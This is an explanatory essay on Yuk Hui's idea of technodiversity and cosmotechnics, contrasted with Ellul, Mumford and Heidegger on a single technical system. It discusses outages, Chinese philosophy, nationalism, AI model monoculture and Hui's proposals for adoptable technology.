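# Technodiversity: the case for many technologies instead of one technical system

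## What a single technical system is, and what technodiversity means

Technodiversity is the existence of technologies that differ in purpose, design and the understanding of the world behind them. The word also names the proposal that people in different places should develop technology along their own paths instead of merging everything into one worldwide system. Its best-known advocate is the philosopher Yuk Hui. In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui (2020) argues that biodiversity and noodiversity, the diversity of thought and knowledge, both depend on technodiversity. People use tools to deal with the land, other species and one another, so a single kind of technology leaves them with a single way of doing so.

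The proposal responds to an older claim that modern technologies already form a single technical system, in which they depend on one another so closely that a change in one forces changes in the rest. Many machines in one place do not necessarily form such a system. In a village with a mill, a forge and a loom, the weaver can keep working if the mill breaks down.

### A food delivery order

Someone orders dinner through a phone app. The phone works out its position from satellite signals, and the app marks it on a digital map. A payment company checks the card with the customer's bank. The app also relies on software in a data centre, often running on computers rented from a cloud company. That software sends the order to a screen in the restaurant, chooses a courier and sends them a route. None of these parts can finish the job alone, and a change in one soon affects the others. If the app's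 owner promises shorter delivery times, cooks have to rearrange their work and couriers have to ride faster.

Breakdowns reveal the links between technologies. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service disrupted food delivery, financial platforms, games, streaming and the chat app Signal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Amazon said 64 of its own internal services were affected, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025), which also quoted a remark that much of the world relies on "three or four big (cloud) compute companies". During an Uber outage the following month, a courier who had already picked up a meal had no address and no way to contact anyone when the app stopped loading, according to a post quoted by Tom's Guide (2025).

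Having several delivery companies helps with some of these failures. When DoorDash went down for a few hours in June 2026 (Tom's Guide, *DoorDash was down live*, 2026), customers could at least try a rival. But a fault in a cloud service that the companies share can remove that option.

### Three accounts of the technical system

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul worked out the idea at greatest length. He counted as technology machines, advertising, office routine, teaching methods and anything else that people organise for efficiency. Ellul (1980), in *The Technological System*, defines a system as a set of elements in which "any evolution of one triggers a revolution of the whole". The elements also combine more readily with one another than with anything outside. One example, which he takes from the writer Georges Seurat, is the factory. In older factories, separate workshops held stocks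 of half-finished goods, so a breakdown in one group of machines left the others running. In newer ones, material flows continuously through a chain of very large machines, with no stocks to keep the rest running when one fails.

Ellul calls this interdependence the unity of the system. His best example is the computer industry of about 1970, when fast processors were underused because printers, card readers and telephone lines had not kept up, and because manufacturers had not agreed on how to connect them. Progress in one place had to wait for progress everywhere else and for common standards, which in turn pushed the industry toward concentration. Ellul also writes, "The more unity in the system, the more fragile it becomes." He compares the system to an electric network, in which one broken line can delay the 260,000 suburban workers who arrive at a single Paris station, and then the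 factories that depend on them.

He calls technology universal because it spreads into every country and every activity, even speed reading and the chairing of meetings. He holds that technical growth gives people much the same working lives in England, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union, whatever their governments or histories. He acknowledges national differences but considers them secondary.

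His other two features are harder to accept. Autonomy means that technology "maps its own route". Technicians judge each new method by technical standards, and political, financial and moral considerations enter afterwards, either obstructing the method or steering it. Ellul does not treat this autonomy as absolute, and he denies that the system has any intention. Self-augmentation means that the system grows without anyone deciding that it should. Everyone improves the tool or method they work with, and the improvements add up to a result that nobody chose. Harmful side effects do not stop the growth, because people respond by adding more technology at the end of the process and seldom go back to change its beginning.

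Someone can accept that technologies form a single system without accepting that the system is autonomous. The delivery outages are good evidence of dependence, but not evidence that technology steers itself, since the app companies chose to rent their computers and could have chosen otherwise, at a price. Ellul knew the broader objection, which he attributes to the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, that there is no system, only scattered technologies with different aims. He answers that scientists also set aside disturbing factors to find a regularity, and that human choices can be put back later. This defends the abstraction as a method but does not show that those choices matter little. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's thought, observes that he tends to play down economic and government organisations as sources of innovation, and its history of computing supports this criticism. The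 Allied armed forces needed artillery calculations, which led to the early computer ENIAC, and the US Department of Defense developed the network from which the internet grew.

Ellul leaves some room for variety. Engineers who bring a technology to a new country can conceive several solutions and fit them to the climate or the people there, but the most effective one is always chosen. On this view, the world could contain many designs, all judged by the same standard of effectiveness.

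The American historian Lewis Mumford, in *The First Megamachine* (1966), put the origin of the system some five thousand years earlier and held that kings commanded it. The Egyptian kings who built the pyramids had no wheel, pulley or screw, but by Mumford's reckoning they had a hundred thousand labourers, equal to roughly 10,000 horsepower, each with a fixed task in a centrally directed process. Priests supplied the organised knowledge and the belief in a divine king, and a bureaucracy passed orders down without altering them. The work was so accurate that the sides of the Great Pyramid's base, each about 755 feet long, differ by less than eight inches. Mumford calls this arrangement of people the megamachine, includes armies and bureaucracies in it, and regards modern technology as its impersonal descendant.

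Calling the megamachine a machine stretches the word, and the comparison with modern technology is loose, since any very large undertaking requires organisation. But Mumford makes a point that Ellul mostly leaves aside, that uniformity is useful to whoever gives the orders. He remarks that no bureaucracy could govern a thousand little workshops, each with its own traditions and pride. The megamachine was also brittle, and it "went dead" once royal authority failed. Mumford makes an early version of the case for technodiversity in another essay, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Democratic Technics*, where he contrasts the megamachine with small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer. He argues that such production could achieve only so much, but it was widespread and made modest demands, so it adapted and recovered well.

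In *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui (2025) applies Mumford's term "megamachine" to the city-state, the empire and the modern state, and adds that modern technology has put the whole world on one timetable. He noticed this timetable when it was disrupted during the pandemic. In the summer of 2021, a postcard he sent from Berlin took more than two months to reach Japan, longer than the writer Mori Ōgai's mail to Tokyo had taken over a century before.

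The German philosopher Martin Heidegger instead locates the sameness in how things appear to people before they build anything. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he accepts the usual definition of technology as a means to human ends, but says it misses what is distinctive about modern technology. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine and left the river as it was, while a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure for turbines that feed a power network. Everything in that chain stands ready for further use, a condition Heidegger calls "standing-reserve". He calls the way of seeing things as standing-reserve "enframing" (in German, *Gestell*). He thinks it extends to people as well, and points to the phrase "human resources" and to a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but now, knowingly or not, serves the paper industry's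 demand for cellulose.

Hui applies this to food delivery. He describes a courier who makes up for the algorithm's imperfections with his own body and risks a traffic accident to avoid a penalty that the data would trigger. In that sense, the app's owner treats the courier's time, the kitchen's capacity and the customer's hunger all as quantities to schedule.

Enframing is an interpretation, and no experiment could confirm it. Heidegger's examples are also less clear-cut than he needs. He contrasts the power plant with the old windmill, which stored no energy, yet medieval millers did store energy by damming streams and keeping the water until they wanted it. Still, the idea explains how technologies that look very different can be alike in the respect that matters to him. Two dams on different continents may have nothing in common as engineering, but their builders regard both rivers as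 stores of power. Heidegger calls enframing the supreme danger because it drives out other ways of seeing, but he denies that it is "a fate that compels".

### Three kinds of diversity

These accounts call for different remedies. If the problem is that one company or ruler controls too much, more owners would help. If the problem is fragility, the system needs parts that do not all break in the same way. If the problem is that everyone applies one measure of success, neither remedy would help. "Diversity" can refer to variety in owners, in parts or in measures of success, and people arguing about technology often switch between these meanings.

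Supplier diversity means many independent makers or owners, whether or not their products differ, as when three delivery apps compete on the same street. Design diversity means that systems use different technical principles, data or components, as when one restaurant takes orders through an app and another over an ordinary telephone line. Diversity of purpose means that systems serve different ends and people judge them by different standards. For example, a neighbourhood kitchen that brings meals to housebound people may want its volunteers to stay and talk, while a delivery company would count that time as a delay.

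Technodiversity in Hui's sense concerns the purposes and ideas behind a technology, so supplier diversity alone is not enough. According to a CCCB Lab article on an interview with him, it does not mean returning to pre-modern technology. Hui himself writes more about creating diversity than about preserving it. He considers traditions essential, but thinks people have to invent something with them.

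The distinctions matter especially for artificial intelligence, where many products can share one origin. To make a large AI model, a company first gathers data, mostly text from websites and books, computer code, and often images and sound. It then runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting base model has broad abilities but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers train it further on sample answers, ratings of its replies, and tasks whose results a computer can check. They or their customers may then adapt it for medicine, law or customer service. Training a base model costs so much that many firms selling AI products start from someone else's. Some developers publish the trained parameters, also called weights. Anyone can download, run and modify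 such an open-weight model, although its developer may keep the training data private.

A market can have many suppliers but roughly one design and one purpose. Suppose ten firms sell chatbots built on the same base model, or on base models trained on similar data by similar methods. Each firm has its own owner, brand and price, so customers can switch if one goes bankrupt or doubles its prices. But an error that entered the base model during training may appear in all ten products, and a trick that defeats one firm's safeguards may defeat the others'. The firms also agree that a good chatbot answers quickly and fluently and keeps customers coming back.

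If one of the ten rebuilt its product on different data and technical principles, the market would gain some design diversity, but its products would still share a single purpose. Conversely, a school might take the same open-weight model as everyone else and turn it into a tutor that counts as a success when pupils no longer need it. The tutor would have a new purpose but inherit any weaknesses of the old design.

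Hui is mainly concerned with the purposes of technology and the world-views behind them. He uses the term cosmotechnics for the way a culture joins its picture of the cosmos to its moral order through technical activity. Community and Indigenous technologists make a related case from practice, while some engineers and economists want several designs for more practical reasons, such as having a backup that would not fail in the same way. Defenders of common systems and central coordination point to what shared standards make possible and to dangers that separate makers cannot manage alone. The two sides disagree about whether technology forces convergence or people choose it, how alike today's AI systems are and what harm that does, and whether spreading control of AI makes it safer.

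## Yuk Hui's argument that there are many technologies, not one

Yuk Hui agrees that every society makes tools, but he disputes the common conclusion that technology is a single thing that some societies have more of than others. *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui 2017) presents his argument as an antinomy, Immanuel Kant's term for a pair of contradictory statements that both seem to have good reasons behind them. Hui's thesis is that technology is a human universal. People everywhere store memory outside their bodies and use tools to do the work of their hands and other organs. His antithesis is that particular cosmologies enable and constrain technology in ways that go beyond usefulness, so that "there is no one single technology, but rather multiple cosmotechnics". A cosmology in this sense is a people's picture of the world as an ordered whole, with a place in it for humans, animals,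 spirits and the dead.

In 1957 Mao Zedong proposed that China should catch up with the United Kingdom and outstrip the United States, a slogan that Hui, in *The Question Concerning Technology In China*, takes as typical of the country's modernisation. The slogan makes sense if all countries follow the same path of technological development. If the antithesis is true, a country can also ask whether it wants to follow that path.

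The contradiction is milder than it first appears. Pavanini's *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective* quotes Hui's description of technical devices as "functionally universal" but "not necessarily cosmologically universal". A hammer adds force to anyone's arm, whatever they believe about iron, but people can differ in what they think hammering is for and how they develop the hammer. In a later book, *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui treats thesis and antithesis as two tendencies at work in every society. The first spreads the same techniques everywhere, and the second makes them different from place to place. The anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan had already drawn a similar distinction. Hui mainly adds that cosmology, as well as the local environment and customs, produces the differences. He thinks modernisation has allowed the first tendency to overwhelm the second.

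### What cosmotechnics means

Hui defines cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". Pavanini argues that this unification comes first, and that tools don't join a science and an ethics that a people already has, as Hui's wording might suggest. People acquire a picture of the world and a sense of what they owe to one another by making and using things, and they never have one without the other.

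One of Hui's examples comes from the anthropologist Tim Ingold. The Cree people of northeastern Canada say that reindeer are easy to kill because the animals offer themselves to the hunter out of goodwill or even love. For a hunter who sees the encounter this way, shooting well is also part of behaving properly towards the animal. Hui's other short example is Chinese medicine, which describes the body in the same terms, such as yin and yang, that Chinese cosmology uses for the rest of nature.

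Modern Western technology also has a cosmotechnics. Hui summarises it as the belief that "nature should be mastered for the good of man", together with the belief that the laws of nature make this possible. The first is a moral claim and the second a claim about the cosmos. Including the West strengthens the concept, because it stops readers from thinking that only other people's tools come with a world-view. But if every technology is cosmotechnical, the word alone cannot explain why two technologies differ, so Hui has to show case by case what a cosmology changed.

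Hui begins with myths. In Greek myth, the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods for human beings, and Zeus has him chained to a cliff. Technology starts with a rebellion that raises humans above animals. The Chinese stories Hui compares with it have no such rebel. The goddess Nüwa makes people out of clay and repairs the broken sky with coloured stones. Shennong, the "divine farmer", invents agriculture and medicine and risks poisoning himself by trying hundreds of plants to find out which are safe to eat. In these stories, people owe their skills to the kindness of ancient sages who had been leaders of tribes. Hui concludes that writers who celebrate a "Promethean" humanity are treating a Greek story as universal. That criticism is fair, but different myths about the origin of technology do not prove that the technologies themselves were different.

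### Tool and way in China

Hui's test case is China, where he hypothesizes that technics, as certain European philosophers define it, never existed. China had machines, but in his view its thinkers had no equivalent of the Greek *technē*, the concept of making from which European philosophy of technology descends. The modern Chinese words for technology are recent coinages that Hui thinks create an illusion of equivalence, so he starts from an older pair of terms.

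Qi (器) means a tool, vessel or utensil, and is a different word from the qi that means breath or energy. Dao means a way or path, and also the principle that runs through everything. An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes* places Dao "above forms" and Qi "below forms". Qi takes up space and Dao does not, yet each needs the other. In Confucian thought, the ritual vessel best illustrates this relationship. According to a long section of the *Book of Rituals*, people can maintain morality only by using such vessels properly. A bronze cup in a ceremony is therefore a tool that helps bring human conduct into line with the heavens.

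Hui retells at length a more memorable example from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. Pao Ding, a butcher, cuts up oxen superbly. When he began, he saw the whole animal. Three years later he saw its parts, and now he works by intuition and hardly looks. He passes the blade through the gaps between the joints and never touches a tendon, let alone a bone. He says a good butcher needs a new knife every year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad one every month because he hacks at bones. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it is still as sharp as if he had just sharpened it. At a difficult spot he slows down and feels his way. The duke who has been questioning him replies that Pao Ding's account has taught him how to live.

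Hui draws attention to the duke's answer, which treats the story of the knife as a lesson about living. Pao Ding reaches perfection by following the Dao in the ox, rather than by improving his tool or even his skill. This also preserves the knife, because it never meets bone. A slaughterhouse manager might instead judge the same work by the number of carcasses per hour. Hui cautions that this is one example from antiquity, and that the relation between Qi and Dao changed repeatedly as thinkers tried to restore it after the decline of the Zhou dynasty, the arrival of Buddhism and other upheavals.

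For Hui, the most important break followed the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, when British forces defeated the Qing dynasty. Chinese reformers blamed the defeat largely on inferior technology and tried to import Western machines while keeping Chinese thought as it was. Hui compares this to Descartes's separation of mind from body, because it assumed that a country could replace all its instruments without changing how it thought. He also cites the historian Arnold Toynbee, who observed that East Asian countries turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century, when the Europeans brought their religion along with their technology. In the nineteenth century the Europeans offered only technology, and the same countries accepted it because they considered it neutral and believed their own thought could control it.

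In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, Hui describes the song of the Science Society of China. The linguist Chao Yuen Ren composed its melody in 1923, and the celebrated intellectual Hu Shi wrote the words. The singers declare that they do not worship nature, which they call tricky and weird, and that they will beat him, boil him and make him push wagons and deliver letters. Older Confucian and Daoist thinkers had looked to nature for meaning. One song by enthusiastic modernisers cannot represent a whole country, but it suggests that those who imported the machines had also adopted the attitude to nature that Heidegger called enframing.

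### What Hui takes from others

Hui accepts most of Heidegger's diagnosis of modern technology, and his view that Greek craft was a different kind of technics, a way of bringing things forth. But he objects that Heidegger recognises only these two kinds and overlooks the technics of cultures outside Europe. Heidegger regarded modern technology as "international", and wrote in a notebook of the 1940s that China would become "free" for technology only if communism came to rule there. Hui reads this as a prediction that China would adopt technology without being able to reflect on it. He thinks that Chinese philosophers who rely on Heidegger's history have reached an impasse, because their own history doesn't begin in Greece. He also expects little from Heidegger's proposed remedy, a return to the Greeks. He remarks that disruptive technologies would continue to spread around the world even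 if European philosophy reinvented itself completely.

Hui takes from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler the idea that people cannot think without technical supports. In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy who has never studied geometry solves a geometry problem by following lines that Socrates draws in the sand. Plato treats this as the soul remembering what it once knew, while Stiegler emphasizes the boy's reliance on the drawing. Hui uses Stiegler's idea against the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan, who believed that traditional Chinese thought could develop modern science out of its own resources. Hui thinks Mou gave too much credit to the mind and too little to technical objects. But Hui also finds Stiegler's history too Western. He notes that calendars from different cultures resemble one another, although the people who used them understood time very differently.

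Stiegler took up the subject himself during the first months of the pandemic. In *Noodiversity, technodiversity*, he reasons that calculation favours what is probable, whereas diversity is improbable, so a world that runs on calculation tends to eliminate it. He wants to rebuild theoretical computer science to counter this. The inference is loose, since a program can also look for rare cases. The argument is still useful because it offers a reason for wanting diversity that does not depend on anyone's cosmology.

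The third influence is the ontological turn, a movement in anthropology. Its members want to take other peoples' accounts of what exists seriously, rather than treat them as mistaken beliefs about a nature that Western science has already described. One of them, Philippe Descola, distinguishes four such accounts. The modern Western one, which he calls naturalism, opposes nature to culture. Descola retells a story from the writer Henri Michaux, who travelled down the Amazon in 1928. When the boat reached the city of Belém, a young woman who had come from the jungle walked into a neatly planted park and sighed, "Ah, at last, nature".

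Hui agrees with these anthropologists that naturalism is one view among several, but objects that they write a great deal about animals, plants and spirits and far too little about technology. Europeans who give up naturalism cannot restore other peoples' earlier cosmologies, because colonisation and modern technology have already changed those peoples. Hui doubts that much can now be done to restore "indigenous natures". Unlike most critics of modernity who praise traditional life, he thinks the way out of modernity has to lead through technology.

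### Biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity

Hui argues that biodiversity and noodiversity, the diversity of ways of thinking, both depend on technodiversity. He relies on Stiegler for the link between technology and thought. If people need technical supports to remember and think, a way of thinking lasts only while its tools, rituals and records remain in everyday use. The link between technology and other species is more direct, because farming and fishing techniques carry ideas about what the soil, the insects and the rivers are for. When one set of techniques replaces all the local ones, people stop using the local ideas, and then the species that the local practices sustained are at risk too.

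*Machine and Sovereignty* uses pesticides as its example. A pesticide is universal in that it attacks biological and chemical properties that insects have everywhere, but the results of spraying it range from beneficial to disastrous depending on the place. Hui blames the disasters on monotechnology, his name for a single kind of technology that "recklessly views itself as the only option". He links monotechnology to what the Indian writer Vandana Shiva calls the monoculture of the mind.

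The pesticide example supports part of Hui's claim by showing that something can work the same way everywhere and still be right for only some places. But the example alone does not show that anyone needs a different cosmology. An agronomist who cares only about yield could study the local insects, find that the spray also kills the ones that eat the pests, and recommend something else. That would diversify the design without changing its purpose. Cosmology comes in earlier, when people decide which creatures are pests and whether a field exists only for this year's harvest or also for the birds and the grandchildren, and Hui's argument depends on this further point.

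Hui is more persuasive about the limits of protecting nature from people. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed setting aside half of the planet as a reserve, which Hui calls plausible but insufficient. Plants and animals did flourish around Chernobyl and Fukushima after people left, but he thinks discussing biodiversity is worthwhile only when people are looking for a way to live alongside other species. The half of the planet that people keep for themselves would still need farms and factories, and Wilson says little about what kind.

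The word "conditions" may also be too strong. Elsewhere in the same essay, Hui describes the three diversities as mutually dependent, which seems more accurate, since a fishing technique, for example, disappears when the fish do. Technodiversity may be the easiest of the three for people to change deliberately, and that would be enough reason to start with it.

### Why the noosphere must be fragmented

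About a century ago the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a "noosphere", a layer of thought that technology was wrapping around the earth and that would eventually converge in a kind of super-brain. Teilhard thought this would bring universal love, but Hui thinks it presents one region's way of thinking as everyone's. He quotes Teilhard's view that the East was "anti-time and anti-evolution", while the Western way was one of convergence and progress. Hui argues that joining a noosphere based only on Western ideas amounts to Westernisation, so he says the noosphere "must be fragmented and diversified".

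Kant wrote that the spirit of trade would sooner or later take hold of every people, and that it could not coexist with war. Hui replies that trade and ships arrived in Asia together with superior weapons, and that "wars and more wars" followed.

Hui recommends fragmentation, but he does not oppose every common standard. In *Machine and Sovereignty* he accepts Stiegler's point that alphabetic writing displaced dialects in ancient Greece but also made Greek literature possible, since without it nobody could read Homer or Plato today. So some standards expand what people can think and say. Hui gives no clear rule for telling these standards apart from harmful ones, and his theory would be stronger with one.

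Hui argues for creating diversity as well as preserving it. He thinks the old relations between tools, beliefs and places have mostly gone, which leaves less to preserve than admirers of tradition suppose. Preservation can also leave the technical system unchallenged. Hui criticises the multicultural picture in which culture consists of "technology-free" customs and cuisines while everybody uses the same machines. He also argues that knowledge people merely preserve has no future. He asks how relevant Confucian moral philosophy is to self-driving cars and sex robots, and whether it could now become anything more than a new-age psychotherapy. He answers that a body of knowledge must be active to have a future, meaning that it must be able to take part in the life of the mind.

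Hui does not count a wider range of products as new diversity. Factories once made identical goods and companies now sell goods for every taste, but he calls this "a multiplication based on homogeneity" because the values and technologies behind the goods remain the same.

### Different technologies, or different attitudes to the same ones?

Pao Ding's knife is a slightly awkward example for Hui because nothing in the story suggests that it differs from any other butcher's knife. A sceptic could say the same of the similar calendars, and conclude that Hui has found many attitudes to technology but only one technology.

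Pavanini unintentionally strengthens this objection. His main example is mind-altering drugs, which people in some societies take together in a ritual that binds the group and connects it to its gods. In Western societies, he writes, drug use is mostly an escape for people at the margins. He calls this basically the same technical practice with two radically different functions. But if the practice is the same, then the thesis of the antinomy is right, and the antithesis applies only to the functions people give the practice.

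But Pavanini's own description shows that the practice is not really the same. The ritual works only with a set dose, at a set time and in set company, and those rules are as much a part of the technique as the substance is. Hui uses "technics" for all forms of making and practice, and by that definition Pao Ding has a technique that other butchers lack, even if they own identical knives. Attitudes change how people use a device, and over nineteen years that makes a considerable difference to the device. The objection therefore succeeds only if technology is defined narrowly as hardware. Hui's broader definition is reasonable, since Ellul, who believed in a single technical system, also counted methods and office routines as technology.

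A second difficulty, which Pavanini raises, is that Hui wavers on whether technology shapes a people's picture of the world or the reverse. In one place Hui writes that any change in a people's technical life directly alters their picture of the world. In another, he suggests that Chinese technology may have developed differently because Chinese culture did not elaborate on time and geometry, which makes the picture of the world the cause. Pavanini proposes that each shapes the other. That is probably right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any history would fit it. A good test would compare two societies with similar needs and materials whose different cosmologies led them to build different things. Hui's myths and classical texts are weaker evidence because they mostly show how people thought about their tools.

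The most concrete case of a difference in design is an anecdote from Hui's first book, which Norton (2022) recalls in *Technology After Hegemony*, a review of a later one. At a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, a European programmer suggested ordering all objects like a family tree. Participants from China and Japan quickly pointed out that this would cause trouble in their languages, which have multiple characters for relatives on the father's and the mother's side. The supposedly neutral design contained a local way of classifying the world. The example is good but modest, because the difference concerns language and kinship, and the engineers could presumably have dealt with it by writing a more flexible common standard.

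On this evidence, Hui has a strong case that societies use and judge technology by different standards, which is what diversity of purpose requires, and a fair case that these standards affect techniques. He has not shown that cosmologies regularly lead to machines that work on different principles, so anyone who wants diversity of design will need other arguments for it.

### Does Hui treat cultures as fixed wholes?

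In a review of Hui's *Art and Cosmotechnics*, Norton raises the charge of essentialism, that Hui gives each culture a permanent inner nature and derives its technology from it. The book contrasts a Western, "tragic" logic of conflict and rupture with a Chinese logic in which opposites continue into each other. Norton points to Hui's statement that each culture has its own cosmology, "a product of its own geography and the imagination of its people". He also notes that Hui at one point treats Europe and the United States as a single entity in matters of art and philosophy. Norton sympathises with the project and believes that Hui is looking for an alternative to both universalism and tribalism. But he complains that Hui's phrasing sometimes still implies fixed identities, and that there are too few examples to correct the impression.

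Hui had already answered part of this in his book on China. There he denies defending any kind of cultural purity, arguing that no technology has an absolute origin because peoples have always exchanged techniques. He avoids comparing isolated concepts as if they never changed, a habit of many sinologists that he thinks "unconsciously imposes a sort of cultural essentialism". His history of Qi and Dao describes breakdowns and repairs, including a repair prompted by the arrival of Buddhism from abroad. Europe changes in his account too. He follows Descola in holding that naturalism became dominant there only in modern times, and that Renaissance Europeans mostly saw the world as a web of correspondences, much as the Chinese did. He also admits that his generalisations have limits and reflect prejudices.

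These replies deal with the accusation that Hui treats cultures as unchanging, but they do less to address the assumption that a culture is a single thing at any one time. When Hui says that every non-European culture must "systematize its own cosmotechnics", he assumes that we can count cultures and that somebody can speak for each. His sources for China are mainly philosophers and canonical texts. The story of the butcher, for example, comes from the *Zhuangzi*, and we do not know what butchers themselves thought. Confucian officials, Daoist hermits and village potters may not have shared a single cosmotechnics.

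Pavanini also warns that anyone describing another culture's cosmotechnics uses the categories and cognitive tools of their own. He recommends making the comparison explicit and including the investigator's own standpoint in it. This would help, and so would evidence from workshops and farms. Technodiversity does not require the assumption that cultures are wholes. Two neighbouring villages, or two trades in one city, could differ in the relevant way, and the argument might be stronger if Hui started with such cases.

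### Does it help nationalists?

A government could easily use Hui's vocabulary to claim that its civilisation has its own cosmotechnics, that foreign criticism is an attempt to impose Western values, and that its censors and missile engineers are defending diversity. Some earlier thinkers followed a similar path. The Kyoto School, a group of Japanese philosophers, wanted to overcome Western modernity by drawing on Eastern thought, and before the Second World War some of them came to support total war as the way to do it. Hui takes their questions seriously but calls their answer "a metaphysical fascism" that we must avoid at all costs.

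Hui separates his project from the traditionalists René Guénon, a French critic of the modern world, and Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian ideologue of Eurasian empire. He thinks they mistakenly turn tradition into a fixed substance, whereas he wants to take over modern technology and give it different futures. He also rejects the milder project of seeking a specifically Chinese or Japanese modernity, partly because it risks depending on nationalism.

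Hui also argues against the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who proposed dividing the world into great spaces (*Großräume*), each under a leading power that keeps outsiders away. Dugin has adopted the idea, and Kyoto School thinkers used it to justify Japan's wartime empire in Asia. In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui admits that a world of several powers seems an intuitive answer to the dominance of one. But he argues that a great space is only an enlarged state, and that Schmitt never explained what would keep the spaces different once they all had the same technology. If China or Russia replaced the United States as leader, the race would continue.

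This reply works well against the most common kind of technological nationalism. By Hui's standard, a state that builds its own chips, satellites and AI models to beat its rivals at the same contest adds a supplier without adding to technodiversity. He also separates place from nation. The political unit he has in mind can be "a city, a town, or a village", and he lists localism and nationalism among the most dangerous games of the twentieth century.

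Hui's argument works less well against a state whose purposes really are different but also bad. Suppose a government designs its networks to produce obedience and justifies this with a sincere doctrine of harmony between heaven and ruler. The technology would join a cosmic order to a moral order, as Hui's definition of cosmotechnics requires. Hui would certainly object, but he could not do so in the name of diversity. He would have to rely on his account of democracy, which distinguishes between people who merely adapt to a technical environment that others control and people who can adopt it and change it for their own ends. The government's network fails that test because the people who live with it have no say in it.

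The test is good, and Hui should probably give it more prominence. It is also a universal standard, so he would have to apply it even to cultures whose traditions reject it. A community that passes the test may still be unable to keep to its choice because, as Hui acknowledges, it might have to develop the same weapons as its neighbours to avoid defeat.

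## What Hui's programme would change in practice

Hui's distinction between adapting to a technical environment and adopting one is the most practical part of his programme, because it implies that people should build environments whose rules they can change. In *Machine and Sovereignty* he presents technodiversity as a search for alternatives to consumerist development and to competition between states. He also ties it to democracy, which he equates with self-determination. A self-determining community develops the protocols and tools it needs to communicate and run its affairs.

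Hui thinks people usually treat technology only as an aid to democracy. The Athenians chose council members with a randomising device called the *kleroterion*, and Italy's Five Star Movement has let its members make decisions online. In principle, everyone with a smartphone could now vote on global issues by pressing a button. Hui objects that people may press the button arbitrarily, and that a choice between A and B excludes every other option. If a town votes on which of two food delivery companies to license, for instance, residents cannot choose a kitchen run by neighbours instead. Hui wants people to have a say in what the options are and the means to build new ones.

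### Adapting and adopting

Social media users adapt when a company changes its interface or its algorithm. They learn the new buttons and the new ways of getting noticed, without any influence over either. Hui compares them to animals in Darwin's theory, which fit their environment or disappear. By contrast, people adopt an environment when they take it over to develop themselves and their community. In *Placing Technology*, Hui told Perera and Koh (2024) that a house is an early example. Its builders arranged walls and a fire around the way they wanted to live instead of putting up with the cold.

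Adoption can involve putting existing technology to new uses. Hui cites an essay on Naples by the German philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, in which a dairy shop whips cream with the motor from a wrecked motorcycle, a use the motor's designers presumably never intended.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, does not guarantee adoption. Hui's example is Android, Google's operating system for phones. As an open-source project it attracted many outside programmers, but Google ultimately decides which applications stay and which phones can install a new version. He asks whether this democratises technology or just absorbs other people's creativity. He simplifies a little, since anyone can build a different system from the open part of Android, and some people do. But the open code does not include Google's app store, which most buyers expect. The licence permits a community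 to adopt Android, but the community would still need programmers, phones that accept altered software and somebody to supply security fixes for years.

A technology's success can also provoke resistance. Record companies sued the file-sharing service Napster, launched in 1999, and won. Hui gives Napster as an example of a technology suppressed to keep the existing order coherent.

Hui goes too far when he treats adaptation as the opposite of democracy. A community's own rules also bind members who voted against them and children born later, and all of them have to adapt. And nobody has time to help design every tool they use. A more workable test is whether the people who live with a technology can change it when it starts to harm them, and how much they would have to give up to do so.

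### The anatomy of technical objects

A community that wants to change a technology has to decide which part of it to change. Hui approaches this decision through what he calls an anatomy of technical objects, drawing on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Simondon analysed technology at three levels: elements, individuals and ensembles (STS Italia, 2025).

An element is a component, such as a spring, a valve or a transistor, that can be used in many different machines. A technical individual is a machine that works as a unit with the surroundings it needs. One of Simondon's examples is the Guimbal turbine, which sits with its generator inside the water pipe of a dam. The water turns the turbine and cools the generator, which would overheat in the open air. This cooling lets engineers make the generator small enough to fit in the pipe. An ensemble, such as a workshop, a laboratory or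 an electricity network, brings together several machines and the people who run them.

Technologies can differ at any of these levels. Two regions might use different elements, combine the same elements into different machines, or place identical machines in different ensembles. For example, a village that owns a small turbine could supply its clinic and mill first and sell the rest, while a power company with an identical turbine would send the electricity wherever it earned most. Heidegger's complaint about the power plant on the Rhine was also partly about the network it fed.

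On this analysis, a community can have its own technology without inventing its own transistor. But using technology for different purposes does not protect people from faults in the parts they share. If a village and a power company buy the control chips for their turbines from the same factory, a fault in those chips would stop both turbines.

### A social network made of projects

In *Collective Individuation* (2012), Hui and Harry Halpin, who worked at the World Wide Web Consortium, proposed a social network whose basic unit is a group with a project. This is Hui's most detailed design, and it came four years before his book on China introduced cosmotechnics.

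They start with the data model, the scheme that determines what a system can record. Facebook's data model is a mathematical graph, in which each point is a person's profile and each line joining two points is a relationship between two people. The psychologist J. L. Moreno was drawing such maps long before Facebook. Girls were running away from a training school in Hudson, New York, at more than fourteen times the normal rate. Moreno surveyed them about their relationships, mapped the answers and used the map to propose a new way of allocating the girls. The school acted on his proposal, and fewer girls ran away afterwards. In 1941 Moreno warned that laying a technical network over existing relationships takes society unaware and "removes it more and more from human control".

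Hui and Halpin object that the graph starts from finished individuals and treats a group as their sum. They prefer Simondon's idea of individuation, the process by which something becomes an individual. A version of the proposal published by CCCB Lab compares this process to a crystal forming in a supersaturated solution, where each ion changes according to its relations with the others. People also become who they are partly through what they do together, and a network that records only persons and links leaves this out. Facebook has groups, but Hui and Halpin complain that it does not give these groups the tools to collaborate.

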